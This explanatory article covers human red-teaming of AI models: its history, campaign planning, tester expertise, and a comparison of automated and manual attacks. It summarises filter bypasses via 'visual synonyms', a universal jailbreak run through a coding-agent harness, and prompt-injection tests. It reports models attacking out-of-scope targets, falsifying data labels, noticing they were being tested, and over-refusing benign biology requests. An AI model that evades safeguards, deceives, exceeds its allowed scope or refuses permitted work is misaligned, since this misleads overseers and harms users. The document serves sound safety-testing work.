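# Human red-teaming of AI systems by vetted specialists: practice, welfare and quality control

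## What human red-teaming is and who does it

Red-teaming an artificial intelligence (AI) system means testing it by acting as someone who wants it to fail or do harm. In human red-teaming, people write the prompts, continue the conversation, and read or view the model's output themselves. A related task, harmful-content evaluation, is judging whether that output breaks the developer's rules and how badly. The same person often does both. Developers want the work done before release because some members of the public will ask a new chatbot for weapons advice or a new image generator for pornography.

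*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red-teaming from automated red-teaming, in which another AI model or a template generates the attacks and a classifier may grade the results. It also describes mixed methods, in which people write a first set of prompts and software generates more from it. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, defined red-teaming broadly as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, such as discriminatory output or unforeseen behaviour.

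### One finding, from prompt to fix

Ahmad and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, which had defences meant to prevent sexually explicit pictures. Testers found that they could get round these defences by using "visual synonyms", innocent-sounding words that led to much the same picture as the obvious ones. The finding consisted of a request, the image it produced, and the testers' reasons for counting the pair as a failure. OpenAI then strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

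This case illustrates most of the field's working vocabulary. A content policy is the developer's written rules on what a model should and should not produce. A safeguard is anything that keeps harmful output from being made or passed on, such as a filter, account monitoring, or training the model to decline. A refusal is when the model declines a request, and over-refusal is when it declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. In the talk summarised in OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), Lama Ahmad, who led the company's outside assessments, explained that a finding may lead to a change in the model, a system-level measure such as a keyword blocklist, or a new policy. A blocklist long enough to stop every visual synonym would probably cause over-refusal by also blocking a medical illustrator. Because people can't re-check every picture after each change, developers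 leave much of that work to an automated grader, a model or classifier that labels outputs in place of a person.

A model can fail without being attacked. While testing the spoken mode of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, red-teamers found instances where it unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering.

The DALL-E case could have gone worse. A tester thought to try indirect wording, but a team that tried only the obvious words would have reported that the system was safe. Someone also had to generate and view the pictures, then judge that they crossed the line, and another grader might have disagreed. So anyone who runs or reviews a campaign (one scoped effort on a particular model or risk) has to ask whether the testers looked for the right failures, whether anyone protected them while they worked, and whether the results can be trusted. Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee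 doing well on the others.

### How it differs from neighbouring work

Content moderators review what users post on a platform and decide whether it stays up. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note that red-teamers deal with very similar categories of content, including graphic violence, hate speech, self-harm and child abuse. They also see companies repeating a pattern from moderation, recognising the need for the work after complaints from users and the press. But red-teaming can affect a person differently, because red-teamers have to imagine the material and get the model to produce it, whereas moderators review what others have posted.

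Data labellers attach categories or ratings to items that somebody else has collected. Red-teamers do similar work when they grade, and the software they use can make the two jobs more alike. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a chat window encourages exploration, while a labelling screen directs testers to specific tasks and yields more structured data. A team looking for unexpected results should therefore probably avoid the labelling screen.

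In a trial of novice uplift, researchers give one group of beginners access to a model and another group only ordinary sources, set both the same task, and compare how far they get. By contrast, a red-teamer who extracts part of a laboratory procedure shows that a safeguard can be bypassed, but not whether a beginner could use the information. This distinction affects how developers treat findings. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) (a system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI is less concerned about one biological answer getting past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help across many steps. Red-teaming alone cannot confirm that hypothesis.

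### Where the practice came from

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence the colour. Gillespie and colleagues relay Micah Zenko's suggestion that the idea goes back to the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. Computer security specialists adopted the term for teams that break into their own organisation's systems to find out what a thief or saboteur could do. Its meaning widened again with generative AI. Testers may still look for ways into the system, but increasingly they try to get it to produce something it should not, through conversation alone.

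Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers early in its model development and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The crowdworkers attacked the chatbot and judged whether its replies were harmful. This method produces many varied attacks, but a crowdworker who doesn't know chemistry cannot tell whether a chemical synthesis would work or only looks plausible.

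Outside experts fill that gap. OpenAI has used them for its leading models since DALL-E 2 in 2022. It brought in more than 50 before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, though Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that police abuse on online platforms. Later in 2023, OpenAI opened applications for a standing Red Teaming Network to replace one-off recruitment before each big release. It listed fields including chemistry, child safety, linguistics and finance, and did not require experience with AI.

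Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers find new risks, probe defences, and bring knowledge that staff lack, such as regional politics or medical practice. Their independence also reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. The case for using them is strongest where a model can do something new and no reliable benchmark (a fixed, scored set of test questions) exists yet, because nobody knows what such a benchmark ought to measure. OpenAI is describing its own programme here, and testers are only partly independent when the company chooses them and sets the terms, but the point about benchmarks does not depend on trusting OpenAI.

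### Who does the work

Large developers have their own red teams. These testers can start early and work on systems that are impractical to show to anyone else for intellectual property or legal reasons. Gillespie and colleagues add that employees usually have secure jobs but may not be free to refuse red-teaming requests or raise concerns publicly.

Individual experts take part for a few hours or weeks. OpenAI told applicants to its network that the commitment could be as little as five to ten hours a year, that it would pay them for project work, and that they would work under non-disclosure agreements. Gillespie and colleagues describe unpaid experts whose reward is reputation, job prospects or credits for using the model. Companies have used experts under more than one arrangement, so an expert ought to ask which one is on offer.

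Outside firms also do red-teaming. Some are small AI security specialists that a company without its own red team can hire. Others are large outsourcing vendors that already supply data labelling, often from overseas, and Gillespie and colleagues see companies trying to shift red-teaming to them. They warn that this parcels work out to a scattered, temporary workforce that is harder to trace and protect. Their essay draws on observation and earlier research on similar labour, not on a study of red teams, and although they work at Microsoft, they used no internal company information. The warning is credible given what happened in content moderation, but they don't report how many people do this work for vendors or under what conditions.

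Governments have set up institutes that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The public can also take part through contests and bounties (payments for reported flaws). At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. The organisers removed enough technical barriers for children and non-programmers to join in.

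### Who tested the models of 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had an unusually long list of outside testers. In the table, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

| Tester | What it tested | Result that OpenAI reports |
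|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (government institute) | Conduct in simulated hacking exercises; sabotage of AI safety research | Attacks on out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access; no sabotage |
| Apollo Research (specialist in deceptive behaviour) | Deception and sabotage in six test environments | In one of them, false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
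| SecureBio (nonprofit) | Biological knowledge and skill; refusals | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of benign ones |
| Irregular (security firm) | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Solved 86 of 226 challenges on one suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan (red-teaming firm) | Prompt injection, with 1,810 curated attacks | Estimated 8.5% attack success across 15 attempts per scenario, against 27.0% |
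| Four unnamed private organisations | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

Of this testing, the four private organisations' work comes closest to human red-teaming, as it combined human expertise with automated methods. Much of the rest was not human red-teaming. Irregular measured what the model could do, and in UK AISI's exercises other language models simulated the responses of every tool that Astra used. The four organisations' clean result should be read with some caution. OpenAI was looking for attacks that unlocked forbidden behaviour while leaving the model competent at the task, so a cruder break might not have counted. The testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, but OpenAI's own red-teamers had more information, and much of the time could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the internal safeguard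 policies. The in-house searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. The company does not rate the internal and external results on a common scale.

Apollo Research had three days to test the model. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo does not consider low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions to be substantial evidence about the model either way.

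SecureBio's figures show why refusals and over-refusals have to be read together. Astra refused far more of the requests it should refuse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66.2%, but it also refused more harmless requests than Sol, which allowed 99% of them. In OpenAI's own biology test, the score for not over-refusing also fell, from 0.989 to 0.978. The company's overview presents Astra as better on both measures. This does not contradict the biology results, because the overview covers many kinds of requests, but a biologist who relied on it would be misled.

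Other cards from 2026 list similar testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, lists safeguard testing by UK AISI and separate external red-teaming campaigns, both on cybersecurity. It also mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which concerned real uses rather than attacks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports on harmful and benign requests separately, and covers both external red-teaming and a live bug bounty under prompt injection. Its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites outside testing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, as consistent with one of Anthropic's own assessments. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic credited CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, in the card for contributing to a biology evaluation.

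These documents contain much less information about the people who test for everyday harms. For self-harm, violence, hate and sexual content, OpenAI reports Astra's scores on sets of difficult conversations, many drawn from real use, but names no outside tester. It says some of its hard requests came from "adversarial human red-teaming" but does not identify who wrote them. Its accounts of outside testing also do not describe how anyone limited what the testers had to read.

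## Planning a campaign

The choices organisers make before testing begins largely determine what a campaign can find. Ahmad and colleagues divide the process into four steps. First, the developer decides what it wants to learn and picks a suitable team. Second, it chooses which version of the model the team will test. Third, it gives the testers an interface, instructions and a format for their reports. Fourth, after the testing, it sorts the results and builds tests from them. The paper dates from November 2024, when most testing still meant sending a system a request and judging the reply. The steps remain useful, but models now carry out long tasks with tools, and software does far more of the testing, so planners face some choices that the paper barely discusses.

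### Questions, threat model and team

A threat model is a structured account of how a system could lead to harm. Ahmad and colleagues reduce it to one question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The developer's own staff usually answer first, because they have seen early test results and know where previous versions broke the content policy. Outside experts then add risks or define the existing ones more precisely.

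A campaign needs a specific question. "Is the model safe on violence?" is too broad to show testers what to try. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a series of campaigns that each addressed a particular hypothesis. In one, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They talked to GPT-5's reasoning version and an older model, o3, side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated the replies. They judged GPT-5 the safer of the two 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). This design is good for comparing two models, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough to release, because a model could win most comparisons and still occasionally give dangerous help.

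OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse: what a model can do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how it compares with another model. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models. A test of safeguards needs the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could carry out. Organisers should write down which claim they are testing before they start, or they may be tempted to choose the one that suits the results.

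The threat model also determines who should be on the team. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. DALL-E 3 had more use for people with experience of misleading images and of bias in how pictures represent people. Language and background matter too. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A hundred people cannot test 45 languages in any depth, so a plan should state the hours for each language.

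Some areas don't need a human team because a trusted benchmark already exists, and running it costs much less than hiring experts. The human campaigns for GPT-5 took more than 5,000 hours from over 400 outside testers and experts.

### Which version of the model to test

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The table gives the main conclusions that a finding at each level can and cannot support.

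| Version | What a finding can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do, and which risks will need a safeguard | Whether a user could get the same output from the finished product |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold; what later training has added to the model's abilities | Whether filters outside the model would have caught the output |
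| Unreleased, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether an attack gets past refusals and filters together | Whether live monitoring and account bans would have stopped the attacker |
| Released product | What users actually face | What would have happened before release, when the developer could still have protected everyone |

A conclusion from one row may not apply to another. If a tester gets a usable answer about a dangerous chemical from a model without safeguards, the developer learns that the model has the knowledge, but not whether the finished chatbot would give the same answer. A clean result from the released product can also mislead, because a filter may have blocked answers that the underlying model would still give if the filter failed. Further training can make findings from early versions obsolete within weeks.

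A model that has had only its initial training is awkward to use and may look less capable than it is. Developers therefore also make "helpful-only" models, which they train to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biology specialists trying their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scoring how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI calls this expert probing and distinguishes it from red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards. The distinction is sensible because a helpful-only model has no refusals to overcome, and its "failure rate" would not measure safety. The novice scores are experts' estimates, which are weaker evidence than watching novices try.

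When an attack fails against a complete system, the tester often can't tell what stopped it. OpenAI addressed this in its work with UK AISI by switching off selected safeguards so that the institute could test the parts separately. It also gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for safety. Few outside testers get this much access, and those without it should avoid claims about any single safeguard.

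Testing the product also matters because companies build apps on top of models, and the app can introduce its own failures. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* describes researchers posing as teenagers in apps already on the market. One of these apps, Wysa, has 6 million users and accepts children from the age of 13. It played adult sexual games with 13-year-old test personas and celebrated eating-disorder behaviour, and the researchers rated it an unacceptable risk. Testing only the underlying technology could have missed these failures.

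The plan now also has to cover which systems the model can reach. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, had meant to run hacking exercises offline but had misconfigured the environment, which let the models get online. A chatbot that only produces text can't do much damage during a test. When testers work with an agent that can browse or run code, somebody should check the isolation before the first session and have the authority to stop any session.

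### Instructions, interfaces and reports

Instructions typically describe the model and its known limits, the safeguards already in place, the priority risks, and how to record a result. They can be open-ended, leaving testers free to explore, or structured, with fixed topics and threat models. Open-ended instructions suit a new kind of system, because nobody yet knows which topics and threats to specify. But testers then spend their time in very different ways, so the share of conversations that end in a failure means little. Structured instructions let a developer compare results across testers and models, but only for failures the planner thought of.

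OpenAI's campaign on violent attacks combined open-ended and structured testing. Testers chose their own topics and tactics, but all of them rated the replies as they went along and filled in a detailed assessment at the end. A planner with enough time could also start with open-ended sessions and use the findings to write structured instructions.

Narrow designs seem to be common, at least in research. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Nineteen worked only with single-turn tests (one message and one reply), which will miss a user whose distress becomes clear only after 20 minutes of conversation. The researchers argue that practitioners overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Fifteen interviewees were PhD students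 and few worked in industry, so the study doesn't show how large developers plan their campaigns. It is still relevant to anyone who borrows a public dataset. Ten interviewees had used existing datasets, and in doing so adopted the original creators' idea of what counts as harm.

The interface also influences what testers find. An application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests directly to a model, lets a tester run hundreds of variations of a prompt from a script. But it requires some programming, which could exclude a crisis counsellor, and it bypasses any protections the consumer app adds. The app gives the most realistic results. Specialised platforms can show several answers to the same prompt at once, which helps testers spot intermittent failures.

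OpenAI usually asks testers to report the prompt and output or the whole conversation, the type of harm, a risk level on a stated scale, and notes explaining that level. A report on an agent also needs details such as the tools it could use and the safeguards that were switched on. The form should also record how many attempts the tester made, because otherwise readers can't distinguish a failure on the third try from one on the three-hundredth.

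Outside testers should agree on publication terms with the developer before they begin. Under OpenAI's sample contract terms, the output of unreleased models is confidential, and testers need the company's written approval to publish. OpenAI says this protects confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the result. The terms still let the company delay or block an unwelcome paper.

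### What machines do well and what people still find

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that automated red-teaming easily produces many attacks but tends to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that don't work. To try to fix this, OpenAI's researchers had a model brainstorm goals, such as getting a particular kind of illicit advice, and then trained a second model to achieve them. They rewarded the second model when moderation software flagged the reply to its attack, when the reply matched the specific goal, and when the attack differed from earlier ones. OpenAI reports that this produced attacks that were more diverse and still effective.

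Automated red-teaming rewards only the behaviours that someone has thought to specify. Human testers noticed GPT-4o imitating users' voices, but a system set up to search for illicit advice would not have been rewarded for finding it.

Several studies have measured how manual and automated attacks compare, but most of their figures need careful interpretation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform where the researchers' company, Dreadnode, hosts security puzzles. A typical puzzle requires the user to extract protected information from a language model, and the platform confirms success automatically. The researchers counted each user's work on each puzzle as one case. Users who worked by hand solved 47.6% of their cases, while those who used any automation solved 69.5%. Among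 the latter, users who relied on scripts alone solved 76.9%, and those who mixed scripts with manual work solved 63.1%. On certain creative puzzles, however, people who succeeded by hand often did so about five times faster than those who used automation.

This doesn't show that the manual users would have done better with scripts. People who automated their attacks probably had more skill and patience to begin with, and only 347 cases, about 5%, involved automation. The researchers also had to infer automation from the pattern of requests, and they labelled any session of ten requests or fewer as manual, so a visitor who tried five times and left could count as a manual failure. The paper recommends combining human creativity with automation, although its own mixed group did worse than the users who relied on scripts alone, possibly because people turned to scripts on the puzzles they had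 already found hardest.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such comparisons are difficult. Open contests attract many beginners, and some people submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average human result understates what a skilled attacker could do. Comparing results per attempt is also unfair, since software may make orders of magnitude more attempts at very little cost. For planning, it would be more useful to compare how many different failures each method finds for the same money or time.

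*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison of human and software ideas, though not of their labour, because software carried out every attack. Attacks devised by people succeeded 75% of the time, and attacks proposed by the software succeeded 78% of the time. Combining the two sets raised the rate to 82% according to the paper's table, or 86% according to its text. This suggests that the software's ideas were about as effective as the human ones and didn't just duplicate them. Success rates don't show whether either set uncovered a kind of harm that nobody had considered before.

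In practice, developers use both. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 with more than 70 of the company's security and safety experts and an automated toolkit, which extended the testing to almost a million conversations across 18 areas of harm. The team rated GPT-5 highly overall but found it could better recognise and respond to some kinds of emotional distress. In a separate two-week campaign, two outside groups submitted 47 findings on prompt injection, from which OpenAI identified 10 notable issues. The card doesn't explain what happened to the other 37, but it still makes sense to budget plenty of time for sorting reports, since most may be minor or duplicates.

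The most worrying attacks may come from experts who use software well. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its red-teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness (the software that runs a model through a task) that kept applying the pattern throughout a long task. Testing only through a chat window would understate what such attackers can do. OpenAI's playbook also warns that an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look more serious than it is.

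People are therefore probably best used to decide what counts as harm, look for kinds of failure that nobody has listed, contribute knowledge of a place or profession, and check a sample of the automated verdicts. Software can produce variations, repeat them and test them again after every change. It also spares people some unpleasant reading. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more expertise to judge the output and more effort to make the models fail.

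### Simulated users in place of role-play

Software can also play ordinary users, not just attackers. Testing how a chatbot treats somebody in a mental health crisis used to require a person to pretend to be in crisis, often for hours. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that works on AI oversight, published an evaluation that used language models instead. In it, 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases involving suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, talked to 77 model variants from about eight developers. This produced more than 50,000 conversations containing over a million messages, which automated judges scored for 14 behaviours.

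Human testers could hardly have done this. At 20 minutes each, 50,000 conversations would take almost 17,000 hours, more than three times the outside effort on GPT-5. Human actors also vary from day to day, while simulation let Transluce present the same user to every model, which makes differences between models easier to interpret.

People were still essential, but they did different work. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours. Half of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. Transluce also used human labelling to check the simulated users and the judges. It used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic.

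The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the situation as a practical task. For example, recent models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested the user was writing about their own suicide. The older models were no longer available in consumer apps, so Transluce tested them through the API. People who used those apps at the time may therefore have had a different experience.

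Transluce compared the API with the consumer apps for current models and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that point to sources of help. A planner therefore shouldn't assume that the finished product will prevent the model's safety failures.

There are good reasons not to rely on simulation alone. If the 50,000 conversations were spread evenly, each simulated user would have talked to each model only about four times, so the test could easily miss a rare failure. The 157 users also reflect what their designers knew about people in crisis. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that human experts rarely agree on what is safe, so an automated judge that matches one group of clinicians may contradict another. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*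 (2026) presents a similar simulation method called SIM-VAIL and includes a validation study with clinicians. A developer should ask for at least this kind of study before using such a tool in place of people.

Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. Smaller developers may then be able to use them for their own evaluations.

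### Turning findings into repeatable tests

A human campaign tests a model at one moment, and the developer may change that model the following week. Ahmad and colleagues therefore recommend building automated tests from the results. The developer first has to decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, it can write a new one or change how it wants the model to behave. Testers and developers won't always agree, so reports that fit no policy are worth keeping. Some rules can't be tested from a single reply, because the developer enforces them by monitoring accounts.

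Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones the testers had used. DALL-E 3 relied on a language model to turn each user's request into instructions for the image generator, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused the harmful requests or adequately rewritten them. OpenAI could then repeat the test without asking anyone to write the prompts again.

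Red-teaming can also lead to broader tests. Red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then studied whether one model could disguise a message that another could read. The variety of voices and accents in the GPT-4o campaign later helped OpenAI check how well that model served different speakers.

Old findings also make good regression tests, which check that a problem hasn't returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes running the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against the new model, along with new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed set of tests gives less evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

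Repeatable tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gives scores for three successive models on a set of difficult prompts, where 1 means that no output broke the policy. For non-violent illicit behaviour, the score rose from 0.837 to 0.923 and then to 1.000. For harassment, it rose from 0.706 to 0.810 and then fell to 0.790, though the fall is small enough that it could be noise. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, because it chose prompts that its models were handling poorly. A perfect score mostly means that the developer needs harder prompts, and human testers are a good source of them.

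### An invented example: a self-harm campaign

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of a general-purpose chatbot in English, Spanish and Hindi, and wants to know how the chatbot handles suicide and self-harm. The company and all its campaign figures are invented.

The planners choose three failures to look for. The chatbot might help a person at risk to hurt themselves. It might miss a risk that emerges gradually or appears in a request for fiction. Or it might turn away somebody with a legitimate question, such as a bereaved parent, a nurse or a novelist. They leave out eating disorders and psychosis, which need other specialists. Their threat model begins with a distressed adult who isn't trying to trick the chatbot. It also includes a teenager using an adult's account and a person who tries to get round the safeguards.

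Before human testing starts, the company tests the chatbot with a set of simulated users and an existing benchmark, such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI developed that benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute and 28.3% are emergencies. Two specialists independently wrote the marking criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results, so the scores are not an independent clinical validation. They are still good enough for a first pass, because if the chatbot handles obvious emergencies well, the human testers can spend their time on less obvious ones.

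The company recruits 12 testers, four fluent speakers for each language. Two of the four are clinicians with crisis experience and two are experienced red-teamers. Each tester works five hours a week for four weeks, so the team works 240 hours in total. Testers spend three of their five weekly hours on conversations and the rest on breaks, writing up and talking to the campaign lead. At half an hour per conversation, the team completes 72 a week and 288 in total, or 96 per language.

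| Week | Version and interface | Instructions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreleased model with trained refusals, in a chat window next to the old model, with names hidden | Open-ended | Find out what kinds of failure occur |
| 2 | The same model with all its filters | Structured around the failures from week 1 | See which failures the filters catch |
| 3 | Corrected model with all its filters | Half structured, half open-ended | Check the corrections and look for new over-refusals |
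| 4 | Live app, after release to a small group of adults; testers also use accounts registered to teenagers | Structured, with long conversations | Check that the product behaves like the test version |

The company doesn't use a version of the model without safeguards. It isn't trying to measure what the model knows about self-harm, and the testers would have to read worse material for little benefit.

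The planners write the stopping rule before the first session. If the chatbot gives practical help to a user who has said that they intend to die, the company halts the release, corrects the problem and repeats that week's tests. Otherwise, testing in a language ends after its 96 conversations if the last 24 revealed no new kind of failure. If new kinds are still appearing, the company adds a week, then a second if needed. If they are still appearing after that, it stops testing and records the language as unfinished rather than passed. Any tester can stop at any time without giving a reason.

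Twenty-four conversations in a row can reveal nothing new even when there is more to find. If each had a one-in-ten chance of revealing something new, this would happen about 8% of the time. Much larger campaigns also miss problems. SC Media reported that after OpenAI released GPT-5, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, despite the roughly 5,000 hours of red-teaming. The company therefore keeps a channel open for reports after the release and sets aside money to bring back some of the testers.

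Suppose the campaign produces 40 confirmed failures. The clinicians add 20 harmless requests that closely resemble them, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. Software writes 20 variations of each of these 60, making 1,200 test prompts, and the clinicians read a sample in each language to make sure the variations still sound like something a person would say. The company keeps a quarter of the 60, with all their variations, away from the staff who train the model. If the next version does much better on the 900 prompts those staff have seen than on the 300 they haven't, it has probably learned to handle those particular prompts.

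## Choosing and vetting the specialists

Once organisers know which risks they want to test, they need people who can produce the relevant failures and people who can recognise them, and these may not be the same people. For example, a chemist who could tell whether a synthesis would work might not be able to get past the chatbot's refusals.

### Four kinds of expertise

Subject knowledge matters most where a lay reader would easily misjudge the output. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that jailbreaks are often less harmful than they look, because a model may answer a question about bomb-making with inaccurate or fictional instructions. Another thought that only professionals could assess instructions for making poison gas. Without specialists, a team may record a convincing but useless answer as a serious failure and overlook a short, dull one that would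 help someone cause harm. The same problem arises in less dangerous fields. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that testers in medicine and law look for overconfidence and invented citations. OpenAI had scientists help assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

Adversarial skill means knowing how safeguards tend to fail and having the patience to keep trying. A campaign needs it whenever it tests whether a determined person could get past the safeguards. The skill is less useful for testing how a system responds to an ordinary user in distress, and it can make the results misleading, because an experienced attacker may write messages that no such user would send.

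The importance of language and regional knowledge is easy to underestimate. One interviewee described asking a model in English and in Chinese whether long hours on a phone would damage his eyesight. The English reply was harsh and sarcastic about going blind, while the Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged him to carry on. Someone testing in only one language would have missed one of these failures. Fluency isn't always enough. Another interviewee struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he did his research.

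Lived experience is first-hand knowledge of a harm, or of belonging to a group that often suffers it. Gillespie and colleagues recall that social media companies first relied on their own employees to judge content and often underestimated the harms faced by women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. But they warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become extractive. Ahmad and colleagues are particularly concerned about psychological harm to testers from such groups. Campaigns can reduce the burden by paying people with lived experience to help write the instructions and definitions of harm, without requiring them to hold the conversations. In the invented self-harm campaign, for example, someone who had survived a suicidal crisis could review the list of failures before the first week.

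The table gives a rough guide to which risks need which expertise.

| Risk | To produce the failure | To judge the output |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Adversarial skill, if the safeguards are on | Subject knowledge |
| Hacking | Adversarial skill and subject knowledge, often in one person | Subject knowledge |
| Suicide and self-harm | Clinical knowledge, lived experience, language | Clinical knowledge and language |
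| Hate and harassment | Language and region, lived experience | The same, from more than one community |
| Election misinformation | Regional and political knowledge | The same |
| Medical and legal advice | Knowledge of what patients and clients really ask | A professional who knows local practice or law |

### A few experts or many varied testers

The argument for a large group is partly statistical. Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of noticing a certain failure during a session. At least one of three experts working independently will notice it about 88% of the time. If a lay tester has only a 5% chance, at least one of 50 working independently will notice it about 92% of the time.

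However, the calculation assumes that the 50 testers search independently. If they all come from the same university department, they will probably try similar things and miss the same failures, so a smaller but more varied group may do better. Ahmad and colleagues advise varying a team by profession, education, gender, age, location and language, and this is a practical reason to do so. The calculation also assumes that each tester has some chance of recognising the failure. If nobody on the team can tell a working synthesis from a broken one, adding more testers with the same expertise won't help.

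Small groups also make leaks less likely and output easier to review. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a new jailbreak can speed up misuse if it becomes known, and every extra tester could leak it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who helped to run a competition that generated more than two million interactions. The interviewee said it wasn't feasible even to hire people to look at them all.

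A large and varied group suits everyday harms such as stereotypes, bad advice and hateful jokes, provided the organisers have budgeted for grading. A handful of vetted experts is usually better for weapons and advanced hacking. A campaign can also combine the two by letting a large group explore the released product and passing the results that need specialist judgement to a few experts. The large group shouldn't get a version of the model without safeguards, because an amateur might by chance obtain something dangerous and not know it.

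### How researchers choose graders in practice

The interview study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggests that researchers often choose their graders informally. Eight of the 22 interviewees had people evaluate or inspect at least some of the output. One hired graders through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small tasks for small payments. Others used students or colleagues. Most interviewees named no specific criterion for selecting graders. One said his graders had graduate degrees and a good understanding of English. Only the interviewee who used Mechanical Turk saw a significant drawback in his choice, because anonymous workers may rush to earn more.

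All 22 interviewees had computer science backgrounds. None had worked with an expert from another field on red-teaming, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery and several recognised that such experts would help. They may not have felt the need for a clinician or a lawyer because they had defined harm in a way that didn't seem to require one.

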